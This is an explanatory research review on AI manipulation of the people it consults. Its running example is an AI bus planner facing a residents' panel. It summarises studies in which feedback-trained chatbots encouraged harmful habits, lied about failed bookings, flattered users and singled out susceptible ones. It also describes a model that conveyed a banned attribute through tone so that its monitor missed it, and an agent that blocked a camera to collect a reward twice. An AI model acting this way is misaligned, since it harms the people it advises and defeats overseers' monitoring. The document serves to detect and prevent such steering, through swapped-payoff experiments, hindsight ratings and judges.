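The first three ways of consulting would again score 6.4 each. But the persuasion campaign works through information, so it would score 8.4, as it did originally, and the planner would run it. The selective leaflet, which mentions the hourly bus but not the estates that would lose their service, would again raise the planner's score. Moving the cut gives the planner a reason to inform people, but only of facts that help the case for frequent service.

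A more detailed diagram would help only a little. If the council counted only facts that an independent checker had confirmed, the planner could no longer gain by making false claims, but it could still choose which confirmed facts to mention.

It therefore seems better to cut the path through the verdict and reward good information separately. An outsider could choose facts about both plans, and the council could test the panel on them and give the planner points for correct answers. The planner would then gain from what the panel understood, however the panel voted. Someone would have to write a balanced test, and the planner might neglect anything the test left out.

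### Language models

The published experiments use small simulated worlds. A brief search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that trains a language model with a path-specific objective, and no new criticism of that use. Recent research has concentrated on measurement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with people in the UK, the US and India on public policy, finance and health. It separately measures how readily a model uses manipulative tactics and how much it changes what people believe and do. A test of a path-specific objective would need both measures, because a model trained this way might use fewer manipulative tactics but still change people's beliefs and behaviour as a side effect.

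The method would be difficult to apply to a chatbot, because a useful answer usually works by changing what the user believes. If the designer held all of a user's beliefs to their default course, the chatbot would get no credit for explaining anything. The designer would have to separate the beliefs the chatbot may change from those it may not. For example, the designer might let it explain how the two bus plans work while holding fixed which plan the user prefers, but a good explanation can change that preference too.

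Telling a language model to take no interest in the verdict would be much simpler than changing its score, but probably less reliable. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested several leading models on six tasks. Their behaviour responded to incentives in a bargaining task and a committee task, where the incentive was part of the task's structure. It did not respond to them in an inbox-sorting task, as the researchers had predicted. They conclude that stating an incentive in a prompt is not enough to make a model act on it. They did not test prompts that tell a model to ignore an incentive, but a council should not assume that those would work better.

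## Training against manipulation

The council wrote its bus planner's score by hand. Developers of language models more often train them on people's reactions, and a model trained this way can learn to steer people even if nobody designed it to.

### Rewarding a thumbs up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on its users' thumbs up and thumbs down. This feedback is free, and developers have a commercial interest in satisfied users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and repeated four steps until the ratings levelled off:

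1. Simulated users talk to the current version of the chatbot.
2. A language model playing the user rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. Training makes the approved replies more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

The conversations lasted one or two turns and covered four settings, with about 128,000 different openings.

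| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a habit the user is struggling with, such as gambling | Encourage the habit, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | News of a successful booking, although the booking tool always failed and the user could not see this | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Risky choices | A good experience after trying something such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
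| Politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the chatbot nearly always behaved acceptably, apart from some of its advice on risky choices. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

In those runs, every user rewarded the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. The chatbot received notes describing the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on it and the others as independent. With just 2 per cent of users susceptible, it learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and give everyone else proper advice. This earned higher ratings than treating all users alike, because the other users rated harmful replies poorly.

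The chatbot learned to target susceptible users even when the notes did not mention gullibility. In further runs, half the users were susceptible. In one of these, the notes differed only in that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes called them gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may make a safety-trained model more careful. When the notes and opening messages gave no clue, the chatbot learned to tell users apart by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of its conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of those with the rest.

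### Adding safety data and a judge

One of the two safeguards Williams and colleagues tried was to mix examples from public collections of safe and unsafe replies into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75 per cent of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. But they improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests, so a developer could wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away. A plausible explanation is that the chatbot learned to answer the kinds of question in the safety data well, while users' ratings still rewarded harmful replies to other kinds of question.

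The other safeguard was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried giving it a general instruction or a set of written principles. They also had it score harm from 1 to 5 and removed everything above 2. In another version, they trained the chatbot to avoid the rejected conversations. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best.

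In the booking setting, the judge stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. If a judge detects lies but misses nudges, the nudges stay in the training data, and the chatbot learns them if they get good ratings. Letting this judge see that the booking had failed did not help much, and neither did instructions that gave hiding an error from the user as an example of deception.

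In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to produce them consistently. It trained only on borderline cases that the judge considered harmless, and these were apparently enough to move it further toward harmful behavior with each round of training.

A council could have the same problem if its judge rejected only leaflets containing false statements. The planner might then learn to write the truthful but selective leaflet about the hourly bus.

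### From chatbot users to a residents' panel

All these users were simulated, and some settings were artificial, since a real booking tool does not fail every time. Williams and colleagues wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, and do not estimate how often it would. There is also some evidence from real users. According to techyes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong*, OpenAI had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained that ChatGPT agreed with them constantly, and OpenAI withdrew an update. It said the new reward might have weakened the main one, which had been limiting this tendency. This is consistent with the simulations, but it is a single case in which several things changed at once, so it cannot show how much the ratings contributed.

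The experiment also differs from a consultation requirement like the bus panel's, because the simulated users gave ratings and the panel gives permission.

The chatbot also had to serve whoever came to it, so exploiting 2 per cent of its users raised only the ratings those users gave. A planner that chose its own respondents could gain far more from exploiting susceptible people. If 2 per cent of a town of 50,000 were susceptible, the planner would have 1,000 such people to choose from and would need only 15 to fill a panel. A panel of 15 drawn by lot would have no susceptible members about 74 per cent of the time, since 0.98<sup>15</sup> ≈ 0.74.

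Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to exploit individually than users, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it. A council could get some of this protection by withholding residents' details from the planner and sending everyone the same leaflet. Letting residents chat with the planner would remove much of that protection, because the planner could identify susceptible residents from the conversations.

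### How far ahead the system plans

If a system steers people now to collect reward later, one possible remedy is to shorten its planning horizon, the period after it acts that counts toward its reward. Carroll and colleagues found that researchers disagreed about whether shorter horizons reduce the incentive to influence people, and explained the disagreement by separating three effects.

A short horizon prevents a system from learning influence that takes longer than the horizon. It can also make influence a net loss, because the system may not have time to regain what it gave up. But it leaves out later losses, so influence that backfires after the horizon can look worthwhile.

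The last two effects can conflict, as some invented figures for the bus planner show. Suppose a persuasion campaign lowers this year's score by 1 point and raises it by 1 point in every later year. An exaggerated leaflet promising a bus every five minutes raises the score by 2 points this year but lowers it by 1 in every later year, because disappointed residents stop riding.

| Years that count | Gain from the campaign | Gain from the leaflet |
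|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 |

Whichever horizon the council chooses, at least one kind of steering raises the planner's score.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of the campaign result for simple worlds in which the system can change a person's preferences once, irreversibly. Suppose the person's preferences at each moment determine the reward for that moment. If the system can get a higher average reward from the changed person than from the original one, then with a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes the person, because making the change loses only a limited amount of reward while the extra reward keeps accumulating.

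Training over short horizons can still produce manipulation. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained learned to lie and flatter in conversations of only one or two turns. Harmful behaviour did not increase significantly when the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, but they attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make long-horizon manipulation more effective.

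### Approval in place of later results

A system with a short horizon is also less useful, because it has no reason to prepare for anything. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose keeping the short horizon and having an overseer do the looking ahead. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In situation *s*, the system learns to choose the action *a* that maximises

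*r*<sup>I</sup>(*s*, *a*) + *r*<sup>A</sup>(*s*, *a*).

Here *r*<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and *r*<sup>A</sup> is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Ordinary reinforcement learning would instead add the rewards the system later collects. Under MONA, the system gains nothing by setting up a later trick unless the overseer approves of the actions that set it up.

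One experiment with MONA resembles the case of a planner that writes its own survey. The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. The overseer checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole task. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that a bad program could easily pass. With MONA, its programs scored lower on its own tests but higher on separate, better ones.

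In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. After ordinary training, the model hardly ever triggered the monitor, but it scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than an otherwise identical Welsh applicant's. The model trained with MONA scored about as high as is possible without using nationality.

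The third experiment used a small grid world, where an agent could block a camera to be rewarded twice for the same job. It learned to do this when trained with a long horizon but not when trained with MONA. When the researchers made the overseer's judgements less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the job well, but they could still find a horizon that did not lead it to block the camera.

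MONA stops working if the approval depends on results. In a variation on the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the outcome that a fixed copy of the decision-maker reached from each summary. The model went back to hiding nationality in its tone because this influenced the copy.

Suppose the bus planner writes its question in March and the panel votes in May. Ordinary training gives the March question credit for the May vote, so slanted wording earns 7.3 and neutral wording 6.4. Under MONA, the town clerk could rate the question for fairness in March, and the vote would not affect that rating. But if the council asked the clerk to forecast the planner's score instead, an accurate clerk would answer 7.3 for the slanted question and 6.4 for the neutral one, and the planner would again have an incentive to slant the question. Farquhar and colleagues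 describe the same danger with a prediction market, whose traders might spot the hidden nationality and correctly bet on a high reward.

Even with a good overseer, MONA addresses only manipulation that takes more than one step. If the planner wrote the question and received the verdict in a single step, the verdict would be part of its immediate reward and MONA would change nothing. The planner also has an incentive to influence the overseer. It could learn to write unfair questions that look fair to the clerk, and if the overseer were also the respondent, MONA would reward the planner for winning that person over within a single step.

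Another disadvantage is that the system will not learn good strategies that its overseer cannot recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake. This loss seems easier to accept for a residents' panel, since a council has little use for an effective way of asking questions if nobody understands the method. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of that time, and recommended better monitoring first.

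### Ratings after the consequences are known

Someone who rates advice immediately is partly predicting how it will turn out, so an AI adviser can raise its rating by making that prediction too hopeful. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses a language model to simulate what the user would do with the advice and what would follow, and shows the rater this simulation before they rate the advice. The simulated outcome of a given choice does not depend on how the adviser described it, so the adviser cannot improve its rating by praising a bad product.

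The researchers trained advisers for shopping, restaurants and online courses, using a language model to rate them. When the shopping adviser was trained on immediate ratings, user satisfaction rose but the real benefit to users fell below zero. For example, the adviser claimed that televisions had 8K resolution when they did not. When it was trained on hindsight ratings, both satisfaction and real benefit rose.

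The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop in ten scenarios with help from one of two advisers. After choosing, people rated the adviser, found out whether their purchase met their requirements, and rated the adviser again. Buyers could also return the product, which counted as regret. The researchers scored real benefit as −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

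| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People were about equally satisfied with the two advisers until they learned what they had bought. A council that surveyed its panel only at the end of each meeting could likewise not notice that its planner was misleading people.

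The shopping task suits this method well because the adviser cannot change whether a television has 8K resolution. But if the council asked residents to rate a bus network after a year, the planner could spend that year lowering their expectations or changing their tastes. Hindsight would not help with Bob, because he sincerely approved of the conspiracy theories afterwards. An adviser could also exploit anything the simulation left out, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long processes with many stages will need more elaborate simulations.

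Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight feedback because it rewards results, and rewarding results brought back the hidden nationality in their own experiment. For very capable systems, they would rather use an overseer's foresight and deal with single-step tricks such as flattery separately. The two methods fail in different places, so a council could use both. Hindsight works for promises that an independent person can check, such as a bus every ten minutes. Advance approval is better for the question and the leaflet, because the planner could distort any later opinion of them.

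### Penalising predicted changes in preferences

An older paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), proposes penalising the influence itself. Its method trains a model on past clicks to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender, before anyone deploys it. The method then compares the prediction with "safe shifts", which are changes the designer trusts, such as those that would occur if recommendations were random.

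The distance between the two is how much users would engage with the recommended items under their predicted preferences, minus how much they would engage with the same items under the safe ones. In the earlier example, users clicked 50 per cent of angry political posts after a week of seeing them, but would otherwise have clicked 20 per cent. The distance is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 clicks per post. If the designer subtracts all of it from the recommender's reward, the reward for an angry post is 0.2, the same as if it were scored against the users' uninfluenced preferences.

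In tests with simulated users, a recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed the users' preferences towards a single point, and a short-sighted one did so less. By the researchers' measure, the long-term recommender was 35 per cent worse than the short-sighted one, which was 40 per cent worse than one trained with the penalty.

The method depends on an accurate user model, which has to predict how people will react to a recommender that nobody has used yet. A recommender could score well by influencing people in ways the model fails to predict. The method also penalizes good changes that are not on the designer's list of safe ones, a drawback that Carroll and colleagues accept for the sake of caution.

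### Telling the system not to manipulate

Herd suggests a much simpler remedy, which is to build a system that does whatever its principal currently wants. He argues that such a system has no clear incentive to manipulate its principal, because people always want not to be manipulated. The principal can also make avoiding manipulation the most important instruction, and ask the system to explain what it thinks manipulation means until they agree on a definition. Herd thinks language models already understand the idea well enough. Even an imperfect system could help its principal improve it, as long as it follows instructions fairly reliably before it becomes too powerful to correct.

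The reply is that this assumes the system already has the right goal. If developers specify the goal slightly wrong, the system may still gain more from manipulation than it loses by breaking the instruction. Some versions of instruction-following would also resist correction. For example, a system that gives priority to its earliest instructions would not obey a later instruction to stop doing so. Herd concedes that he has not fully worked out how to rank old and new instructions, but he expects principals to be careful about this and to experiment while they can still change the system.

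The bus example shows how the two difficulties, weight and definition, combine. Suppose breaking the instruction takes *k* points off the planner's score, and the planner thinks there is a probability *q* that hand-picking its panel counts as manipulation. Hand-picking gains 2.4 points, so the instruction prevents it only if *qk* is more than 2.4. If the planner is certain that hand-picking counts, *k* must exceed 2.4. But because the main-road riders answer a fair question honestly, the planner might put *q* at only 0.1, and then *k* must exceed 24.

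The council could give the instruction strict priority over passenger numbers. But then even a tiny chance that a leaflet was manipulative would stop the planner from sending it, and the panel would learn nothing. Listing forbidden acts, such as choosing respondents or changing the approved wording, would help more, though the planner could still use any method the list omitted.

Training can also change how a model interprets an instruction. When Williams and colleagues had their trained chatbots reason before replying, the chatbots almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the facts. A planner trained on verdicts might similarly conclude that its leaflet was only helping residents make a sensible decision. The researchers caution that this written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its reply, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

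Instructions are still worth giving, because they take little effort to write and an auditor can learn from them what the system was supposed to do. They are weakest when training rewards the behaviour they forbid.

### Can a judge keep up?

If instructions are not enough, the council could have another AI system check every message. One argument for this is that spotting a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. Suppose a planner drafts many leaflets, predicts the effect of each on the vote, and sends the most effective. A judge with the same ability can make the same prediction and warn the panel.

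Besides predicting a leaflet's effect, the judge needs some standard for telling good reasons from tricks, because an honest leaflet about the weak bridge would also change the vote. The judge also sees only the leaflet the planner chose. The planner rejected nineteen others that were less favourable to frequent service, but without seeing those, the judge may take the twentieth for an ordinary leaflet that happens to be persuasive.

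The judge can overcome part of this disadvantage by looking at many messages together. If each leaflet were equally likely to lean either way, ten in a row would favour frequent service only about once in a thousand times. But nine votes may already have been held by the time the judge sees the tenth leaflet, and sometimes the facts do favour frequent service. The council could also require the planner to submit all its drafts, so the judge could see which ones it chose not to send.

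Training creates a further problem because it can reinforce manipulation that the judge misses. Suppose a judge catches 99 per cent of slanted leaflets, independently each time. If the planner produces 200 of them during training, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87 per cent. If that leaflet wins votes, training makes similar ones more likely. It is therefore not enough for the judge to match the planner's skill on a single message. The booking experiment supports this, since GPT-4o-mini missed the nudges even though it is generally a stronger model than the small Llama it was judging.

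Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. A council could therefore use one judge to filter the training data while keeping a second judge out of training, so that the planner has no chance to learn what the second judge misses.

### What developers say they aim for

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. OpenAI lists "avoiding steering users with an agenda" among the framework's aims. Under the Spec, models should be objective by default, try to understand the user's goals, and offer criticism where appropriate.

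This comes close to what a council would want from a planner that informs its panel. But a developer can sincerely aim for this behaviour while training on a reward that works against it, as may have happened when the GPT-4o update used a reward based on users' approval. The aim also concerns how a model treats the user it is talking to, so it does not settle whom a planner should recruit for a panel or when it should call a vote. A planner could do both without saying anything slanted to anyone.

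Before buying a planner, a council should therefore ask the developer what the training rewarded as well as how the model is meant to behave. It should ask whose reactions counted, whether those reactions came before or after the consequences, whether the model could tell who would rate it, and what any judge removed from the training data. If people's approval was part of the reward, a written commitment not to steer them is weak evidence that the planner won't.

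## Testing a system for steering

A council can learn what to look for in a bus planner from the developer's answers about training, but not what the planner will do. To find that out, the council can run the planner's consultation as an experiment, even without seeing how the planner works inside.

### Swapping the payoffs

The swapped-payoff test changes which verdict benefits the system, keeps the facts the same, and checks whether respondents' answers move. It turns Armstrong's idea of rescaling an AI's goals to expose manipulation, from *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, into an experiment with real respondents. An evaluator could test the bus planner as follows:

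1. Prepare two versions of the planner. One scores 10 for frequent service and 4 for wide coverage, as before. The other scores 4 for frequent service and 10 for wide coverage.
2. Fix what each plan would deliver, including routes, fares and waiting times.
3. Divide the town's residents into two pools at random, and give each version one pool to consult. Do not tell residents the scores.
4. Let each version recruit, inform and question people as it normally would.
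5. Compare how often the two groups choose frequent service.

Holding each plan's results constant, whatever the planner earns, prevents a false finding of steering. Otherwise, a planner that earned more from wide coverage might run it better. The planner could then honestly promise more in its leaflet, and residents would have a good reason to prefer wide coverage.

The test can catch steering that uses only true statements. Under the original scores, a steering planner would omit the main road's weak bridge from its leaflet. After the swap, it would mention the bridge on the front. A fact-checker would find no errors in either leaflet, even though the two would lead to different votes.

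*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports that Salvi and colleagues ran two similar experiments with 2,012 shoppers. They randomly chose which eBooks were sponsored, so the books' quality could not explain a general preference for sponsored ones. People chose sponsored books substantially more often when an AI system actively promoted them in conversation than when they appeared in ordinary search results.

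*Loyalty Capture* (2026) shows what an evaluator can get wrong without such a comparison. In one trial, a model noted that ending a research programme would lift a company's income past the target for the chief executive's bonus, and then argued for moving the money to proven products. The model might have been acting to secure the bonus, or it might have been cautious about investment. The study compares beneficiaries to help distinguish between these explanations.

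The swap works only if the planner responds to its new score. A planner that works out its strategy afresh will adapt at once, but a trained one will keep its old behaviour until the evaluator retrains it. Results also vary by chance between training runs. Suppose the evaluator trains three planners with each payoff, and every planner in one set gets more votes for frequent service than any planner in the other. If the payoff made no difference, a split like this, in either direction, would still happen one time in ten. With four planners in each set, it would happen one time in 35, so the evaluator needs at least four per set to get a result at the usual 5 per cent level.

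To check whether the planner has led people to approve whatever it proposes, the evaluator can add a plan that independent panels almost always refuse. If the panels approve it 5 per cent of the time and the planner's respondents 40 per cent, testing about 20 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

When people's answers are ratings, the system has no favoured verdict for the evaluator to swap. The evaluator can instead compare two versions that provide the same service, only one of which is rewarded for its ratings, and see whether that version gets higher ratings.

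### How many people a test needs

Researchers commonly design experiments for 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level. This means that a real effect of the expected size produces a significant result 80 per cent of the time, while chance alone produces one 5 per cent of the time. If *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the proportions choosing frequent service in two equal groups, each group needs about

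*n* = 7.85 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

people. The constant 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level.

| Comparison | Percentage choosing frequent service | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted question and neutral question | 55 and 40 | About 170 |
| Questions slanted in opposite directions | 55 and 25 | About 40 |
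| Everyone, when the planner moves 2 per cent of people by 50 points | 41 and 40 | About 38,000 |
| Only the people it moves | 90 and 40 | Fewer than 20 |
| A group in which it moves one person in five | 50 and 40 | About 385 |

If the planner slants its question equally hard in either direction, swapping the payoffs doubles the gap from 15 points to 30, so the evaluator needs only about a quarter as many people.

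Targeted steering is far harder to detect. A planner that moves 2 per cent of people by 50 points moves the average by only 1 point. Detecting that shift would take about 76,000 people in total, so a town of 50,000 is too small for the test. The effect is obvious among the susceptible 2 per cent.

These figures assume that people answer independently, but panel members who talk to one another don't. With panels of 15 and a correlation of 0.1 between members' votes, the evaluator needs 1 + 14 × 0.1 = 2.4 times as many people. Comparing a slanted question with a neutral one would then take about 28 panels in each group instead of 170 separate people.

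### Finding susceptible people in advance

A test of the whole town can miss a planner that exploits a few residents, so the evaluator has to examine susceptible groups separately. The evaluator can find them by asking residents several questions on unrelated subjects, slanting some of the questions, and noting whose answers follow the slant. The evaluator can also ask who has no settled view about buses and who relies heavily on AI advice.

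Evaluators can also look for differences in how the system treats people, since it cannot target them without treating them differently. Williams and colleagues gave one of their manipulative chatbots two versions of the same simulated user, a man three days into giving up methamphetamine, which differed only in his character traits. The chatbot told the version who depended on the chatbot to take the drug, and warned the other about relapsing. An evaluator could similarly send a bus planner matched profiles and compare the leaflets it writes for them, before any real resident takes part.

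The profiles should vary every detail the planner can see, not just obvious signs of vulnerability, because the chatbot also learned to target users by their favourite colour. With enough real respondents, the evaluator can use half to search for the group whose answers change most and the other half to check the finding. Without this check, testing 20 groups at the 5 per cent level gives a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm (if the tests are independent). A stricter level of 0.25 per cent for each group would reduce that chance to about 5 per cent, but would nearly double the number of people needed.

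### Comparing with a default consultation

The swapped-payoff test cannot detect influence that is the same under both payoffs. To detect it, the evaluator can run the default consultation alongside the planner's and randomly assign residents to one or the other.

A test for steering could follow the design of *Can AI interview?* (2026), which randomly assigned people to a human or an AI interviewer and gave both interviewers the same instructions and chat window. People knew which kind of interviewer they had, which may have affected their answers. A council could avoid this by not telling either group who wrote its question until after the vote.

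The default group also shows how often people shift without a hidden incentive. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), people discussed emotional dilemmas with an AI agent. They shifted towards a harmful option in 42.3 per cent of cases when the agent had a hidden incentive, and in 12.8 per cent when it was neutral. Without the neutral group, an evaluator might have attributed all the shifts to the incentive.

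Accurate information can also change people's answers. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) asked people to approve or refuse requests from AI agents. They approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, 39 with more information laid out as a log, and 29 with the same information presented differently. The added information accounts for 27 of the 37 fewer approvals. The remaining difference of 10 could be due to chance, and the study was too small to tell. By the formula above, reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about 455 independent decisions in each group.

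A bus council could separate the effect of the facts from the effect of their presentation by adding a third group. This group would get the default consultation plus the planner's verified findings, rewritten by an independent writer. If it votes like the planner's group, the findings probably explain the shift in votes. The planner may still have chosen what to investigate, so someone else should look for facts it left out.

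*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses a more demanding default, the deliberative poll. A random sample of citizens gives its views, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions competing experts, and then gives its views again. The researchers took results on 65 proposals from four earlier US polls of this kind. They then recruited 4,088 Americans, most of whom discussed some of the same proposals with one of six AI models, while a control group chatted with a model about travel.

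After the AI conversations, support for each proposal tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls. The control group showed no such pattern. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the models' influence was broadly desirable for people's understanding. But the conversations did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which the polls had reduced by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. People's views also became slightly more spread out, though not significantly more than in the control group.

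This is encouraging, but a similar result for a bus planner would not show that it wasn't steering people. The researchers gave the models no stake in the answers, and a model could steer on one of the 65 proposals while barely changing the correlation across all of them. A difference from the poll doesn't prove harm either, because experts choose the briefing material, old polls go out of date, and a model may have useful information that the citizens never heard. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences one at a time and consider those that benefit the model's developer especially concerning.

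### Checking who was asked and when asking stopped

Some steering is easier to find in the records than in the votes. Suppose 30 per cent of residents live on the main road, and 10 of the planner's 15 panel members do. A fair draw would select 10 or more of them only about four times in a thousand. One such panel is enough to raise suspicion, whereas a comparison of votes might need hundreds of people.

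The evaluator should compare the address list with everyone the planner invited, reminded, heard from and dropped. This works only for characteristics that the council records, so a planner that picked cheerful people from every street would pass.

An evaluator can check the timing by choosing some consultations at random and continuing to supply evidence after the planner wants to stop. The planner in the earlier example called the vote once the panel's confidence in frequent service reached 50 per cent. In 100 such consultations, about 80 would have ended in a vote for frequent service, and the full evidence would reverse about 40 of those votes but hardly any of the 20 for wide coverage. If nearly all the reversals go against the planner's preferred plan, that suggests the planner timed the vote to favour that plan.

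### Why standard safety tests missed manipulative chatbots

A council might hope to skip all this and rely on a model's published safety scores. Williams and colleagues gave their manipulative chatbots three standard tests:

- 1,070 quiz questions in four versions each, to see whether the chatbot changes its answer when the user suggests one
- 210 arguments, poems and mathematical solutions in five versions each, to see whether its feedback becomes kinder when the user claims to like or to have written the work
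- 400 unfinished sentences with 25 completions each, to see whether it writes anything toxic

Each chatbot gave about 15,000 responses. Training on users' ratings often made no difference to the scores, even when every user had rewarded harmful behaviour. When only 2 per cent of therapy users were susceptible, the scores were no worse than before training.

The chatbots' bad behaviour spread beyond their training examples to new topics and sometimes to new tasks. For instance, a chatbot trained to give risky advice also lied consistently about bookings. The tests failed because they contained nothing like those situations.

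Williams and colleagues suggest examining a model's replies to the kinds of conversation it was trained on, which usually requires the developer's help. Another language model can help pick out blatant cases of steering.

### What current manipulation tests measure

Google DeepMind has developed a more direct test and first released results from it with Gemini 3 Pro in 2025. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* adds detail from nine studies with 10,101 people. Participants gave an opinion on a policy, an investment or a food supplement, then either talked to the model or read a set of cards, and gave their opinion again. They could also back their opinion with money from their bonus.

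In one version of the experiment, the researchers told the model to pursue a hidden goal with manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive anyone. On policy questions, 30.3 per cent of its responses in the first version contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, compared with 8.8 per cent in the second. Yet the two versions changed people's minds on policy about equally, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in people's views. Counting tactics is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how people's answers change.

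The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health. Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Google DeepMind (2026) concludes that success in one domain does not predict success in another. A bus council should therefore test its planner on bus questions and with its own residents.

This test has several limits when applied to a consultation. It measures what a model can do when told to persuade, but a planner pursuing its score might do more or less. The cards also argued for one side, so the study does not show how far the model moved people compared with neutral information. The eight tactics do not include choosing respondents or leaving out inconvenient facts.

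Tests of agents that put questions to people mostly measure whether they ask enough. In *iPrefBench* (2026), the best agent obtained 44.3 per cent of the information available only by asking. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 situations in which they could act, ask permission, ask for information or refuse. Every model stopped to ask less often when it had to carry out a task than when it judged a proposed action. Rewording a question without changing its meaning changed how often a model acted by up to 52.5 percentage points. An evaluator should therefore watch the planner run a real consultation instead of asking it what it would do.

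Neither benchmark measures whether an agent's questions push people towards the answer that benefits the agent. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* comes closer. Its shopping agent steers shoppers by choosing what to ask them, but the shoppers are simulated.

### Simulated respondents

Simulated people are cheaper to test on than real ones, and an evaluator can expose them to manipulation that would be unethical to try on real people. But *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found them unreliable when it compared simulated customers with real ones from the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria in tests of a retail assistant. The simulated customers made the assistant look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. They substituted least well for speakers of African American and Indian English, so a simulation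 could misrepresent some of the residents a council most needs to protect.

*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) warns that experiments on simulated users can be confounded, meaning that the groups differ in more than the treatment. For example, if an evaluator tells a language model that a resident has read a leaflet about main-road buses, the model may play someone who lives on the main road. The difference in votes would then reflect the imagined address as well as the leaflet. Simulations are useful for finding problems before a trial, but a planner should not pass the test based on simulated votes alone.

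### If the system recognises the test

A system may also behave well only when it detects a test. Training could in principle teach it to respond to some detail that reveals a test, much as the chatbot responded to favourite colours.

The evaluator cannot hide the swapped payoff, because the planner has to know its score to respond to it. But the council can make such changes routine by choosing at random which option scores more in minor decisions where either outcome is acceptable, such as which of two stops gets a shelter. Each of these ordinary consultations would then provide test data, and an unusual payoff would no longer reveal a test. The planner would sometimes be working for the less useful option, and it might still behave differently when more was at stake.

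The planner's own denial that it steered anyone is weak evidence, because the manipulative chatbots also rationalised their harmful replies. A confession may be no more reliable, since a model may simply give in to the accusation. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six older models to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. When a user simply contradicted them, they reversed between 15 and 34 per cent of their judgements, and their average accuracy fell.

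### What a pass establishes

The swapped-payoff test and the comparison with a default work best together. In this table, the default comparison uses the planner's original scores.

| Swapped-payoff test | Comparison with default | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | No difference | Any steering is too small or too narrowly targeted for the tests to detect |
| No difference | Difference | Honest new facts, a side effect, or a slant that does not depend on the payoff |
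| Difference | Difference | The planner steers people towards whichever plan scores more |
| Difference | No difference | The planner steers mainly when residents would otherwise reject its preferred plan |

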